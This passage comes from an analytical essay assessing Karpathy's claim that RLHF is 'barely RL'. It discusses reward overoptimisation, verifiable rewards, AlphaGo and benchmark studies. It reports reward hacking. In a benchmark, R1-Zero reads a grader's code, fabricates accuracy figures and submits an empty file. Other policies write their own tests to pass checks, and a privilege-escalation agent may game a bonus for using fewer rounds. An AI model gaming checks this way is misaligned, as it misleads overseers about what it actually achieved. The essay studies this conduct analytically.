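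A short run can also deliver most of the benefit. In Gao's formula, stopping at half the ideal number of steps gives about 85 percent of the possible gain. Karpathy himself calls RLHF "net helpful". He guesses that it helps because judging answers is easier than writing them, though he says in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* that this is not well established.

He also thinks RLHF can reduce invented facts. If the reward model can detect when the policy makes something up, it can give that answer a low score, and the policy learns to be careful when it is unsure. This depends heavily on the reward model, and the English one that Zheng and colleagues trained gave lower scores to answers that admitted a lack of information.

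### Whether other rewards allow endless training

In the video, Karpathy shows a chart from DeepMind's AlphaGo paper. A version that imitated expert games leveled off below Lee's strength, while the version that used reinforcement learning passed him. He thinks DeepMind could have kept training it but stopped because of the cost. He says a language model with verifiable rewards could likewise train for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

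DeepSeek's choices support Karpathy up to a point, since it trained for far more steps with rule-based rewards than with preference-based ones. But Go has two advantages that most tasks with verifiable rewards lack. Winning is the whole goal, so the reward leaves nothing out. Self-play also gives the program a stronger opponent whenever it improves, whereas a fixed set of mathematics problems does not get harder.

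Verifiable rewards usually measure only part of what a developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, so a policy can earn full reward with unsound reasoning. The policies in the SimHack experiments passed coding checks by writing their own tests.

Karpathy also complained to Patel that if three of 100 attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, training reinforces every token in those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". The problem is noise, since no policy is exploiting anything, but it makes his "actual" reinforcement learning look less impressive than it did in the 2024 post.

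#### Shortcuts on a benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching log files. The models could run commands on a computer, and each job offered a way to cheat. In one, the model had to build and test a prediction program, but the submission checker looked only for three accuracy figures and a file with the program's name. R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty file.

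R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same architecture and pretraining, so Thaman compared them directly. Across four families of tasks, V3 took a prohibited shortcut 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time and R1-Zero 12 to 16 percent. This fits the idea that long training on verifiable rewards teaches a model to exploit checks, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The two models differ in everything that came after pretraining. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, which R1-Zero did not have, and that stage may have taught V3 to follow instructions as written.
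- It is an observational comparison of one pair of models. He finds the same direction at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but this relies on his own judgment of which models lean more on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, he puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of the newer Sonnet 4.5.
- The samples are small. Each model attempted 10 instances of each family, with six steps in each. One shortcut in 60 steps would already be 1.7 percent, so V3's rates for single families cannot be simple counts from those runs. The main text does not explain how Thaman calculated them.
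- The benchmark shows how finished models behave on new tasks. It does not show that R1-Zero gamed its reward during training, or when it would have started.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and took them 1 to 2 percent of the time on harder ones. According to Thaman, their training included reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does not have to produce a model that often takes shortcuts.

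Thaman also repaired the environments, for example by hiding the grader's files and requiring stricter output formats. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks that models completed barely changed. This supports Karpathy's view, because an engineer can read a fixed check and close a loophole in it, which is much harder to do inside a neural network. However, Thaman expects the repairs to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

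#### A sound check and a declining policy

A run can also go wrong when the check is sound. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to gain full administrator rights on a Linux machine, starting from an ordinary user's account. The policy succeeded if it read a random secret that only an administrator could open.

The team trained the same starting model for 1,000 steps with each of four rewards. One rewarded only success, and the others added a bonus for using fewer rounds (calls to the model), taking less time, or both. Every 100 steps, the team tested the policy 100 times on held-out machines with different passwords, file names and vulnerable programs. The starting model succeeded 76 percent of the time within 20 rounds.

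| Reward | Step of the chosen checkpoint | Held-out success at that step | Held-out success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 88% | 83% |
| With a bonus for fewer rounds | 400 | 90% | 75% |
| With a bonus for less time | 300 | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 200 | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high in all four runs, and Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. With the bonus for using fewer rounds, they think the policy may also have gamed the reward. It often tried familiar attacks in its first round, before looking for evidence that they would work. This saves rounds on machines like those in training but wastes them on unfamiliar ones.

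Of these declines, only the drop from 90 to 75 percent is clearly too large to be chance, while the drop from 90 to 87 could be. With 100 tests, a success rate near 90 percent has a standard error of about three points. The team also chose the best of ten checkpoints, which favors lucky results, so later scores would tend to be lower even if the policy had not changed.

The team kept the checkpoint from step 300 of the run with the time bonus, the kind of early stopping that Karpathy describes for RLHF. Stopping after a few hundred steps therefore does not show that a team's reward came from a neural network.

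### Three meanings of "barely RL"

The phrase "barely RL" could mean that RLHF is not formally reinforcement learning, that its effects are modest, or that it cannot make use of more training.

#### Formally

Karpathy accepts that RLHF is formally RL. In the video he says "RLHF is RL, obviously", but that it lacks the magic of a method that can run indefinitely.

Reinforcement learning researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply to his post. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back* summarized his argument and presented RLHF as a stopgap, but quoted no one who disagreed. The closest published discussion is Panchenko's *RLHF without RL*, which appeared in the blog track of a 2024 machine learning conference three months before the post. It addresses the formal question of whether RLHF counts as reinforcement learning. Some people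 doubted that it did because the environment is just the model itself and training collects no new data, since human judgments enter only through the reward model. Direct preference optimization, which needs no reinforcement learning, had added to the doubts.

These objections also apply to the training that Karpathy admires. A policy that solves mathematics problems also learns from its own attempts, scored by a fixed check, and AlphaGo learned from games against itself. Lambert describes RLHF and training on verifiable rewards as the same loop with different rewards. On this view, anyone who says RLHF isn't RL because it gathers no outside data would have to say the same of the others.

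#### In the size of its effect

Karpathy says that RLHF "slightly improves your model" but does not say how he measured this. The gains in OpenAI's summarization work and Amazon's 29 iterations were large, at least as judged by people or by a language model used in their place.

The effect on problem solving is much smaller. Amazon's mathematics scores barely moved, and longer runs at OpenAI and DeepSeek lowered some benchmark scores. "Modest" is therefore a poor description if the aim is a chatbot that people like using, but a fair one if the aim is a model that reasons better than people, which is what Karpathy wanted from reinforcement learning.

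Lambert's *Lecture 5* repeats a comparison that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2016, in which pretraining is the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The cherry includes both RLHF and training on verifiable rewards, although Lambert notes that training agents may use a larger share of the computation. The comparison describes how much training each stage involves, and a stage that uses little computation can still change a model's answers substantially.

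#### In what more training buys

The evidence on short runs best supports the claim that RLHF cannot benefit from unlimited training. More steps against the same reward model eventually stop helping, whether the run plateaus under a KL penalty or quality declines without one.

A team can still use more computing power for RLHF, on a larger reward model or on another run after collecting new comparisons.

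Normann's policy also stopped improving on a fixed set of training scenarios, even though its reward for success was sound. That team could use a program to generate more kinds of machine, while a team using RLHF would have to pay people to compare more answers. Karpathy's contrast between the two kinds of training is real, but much of it is due to that difference in cost.
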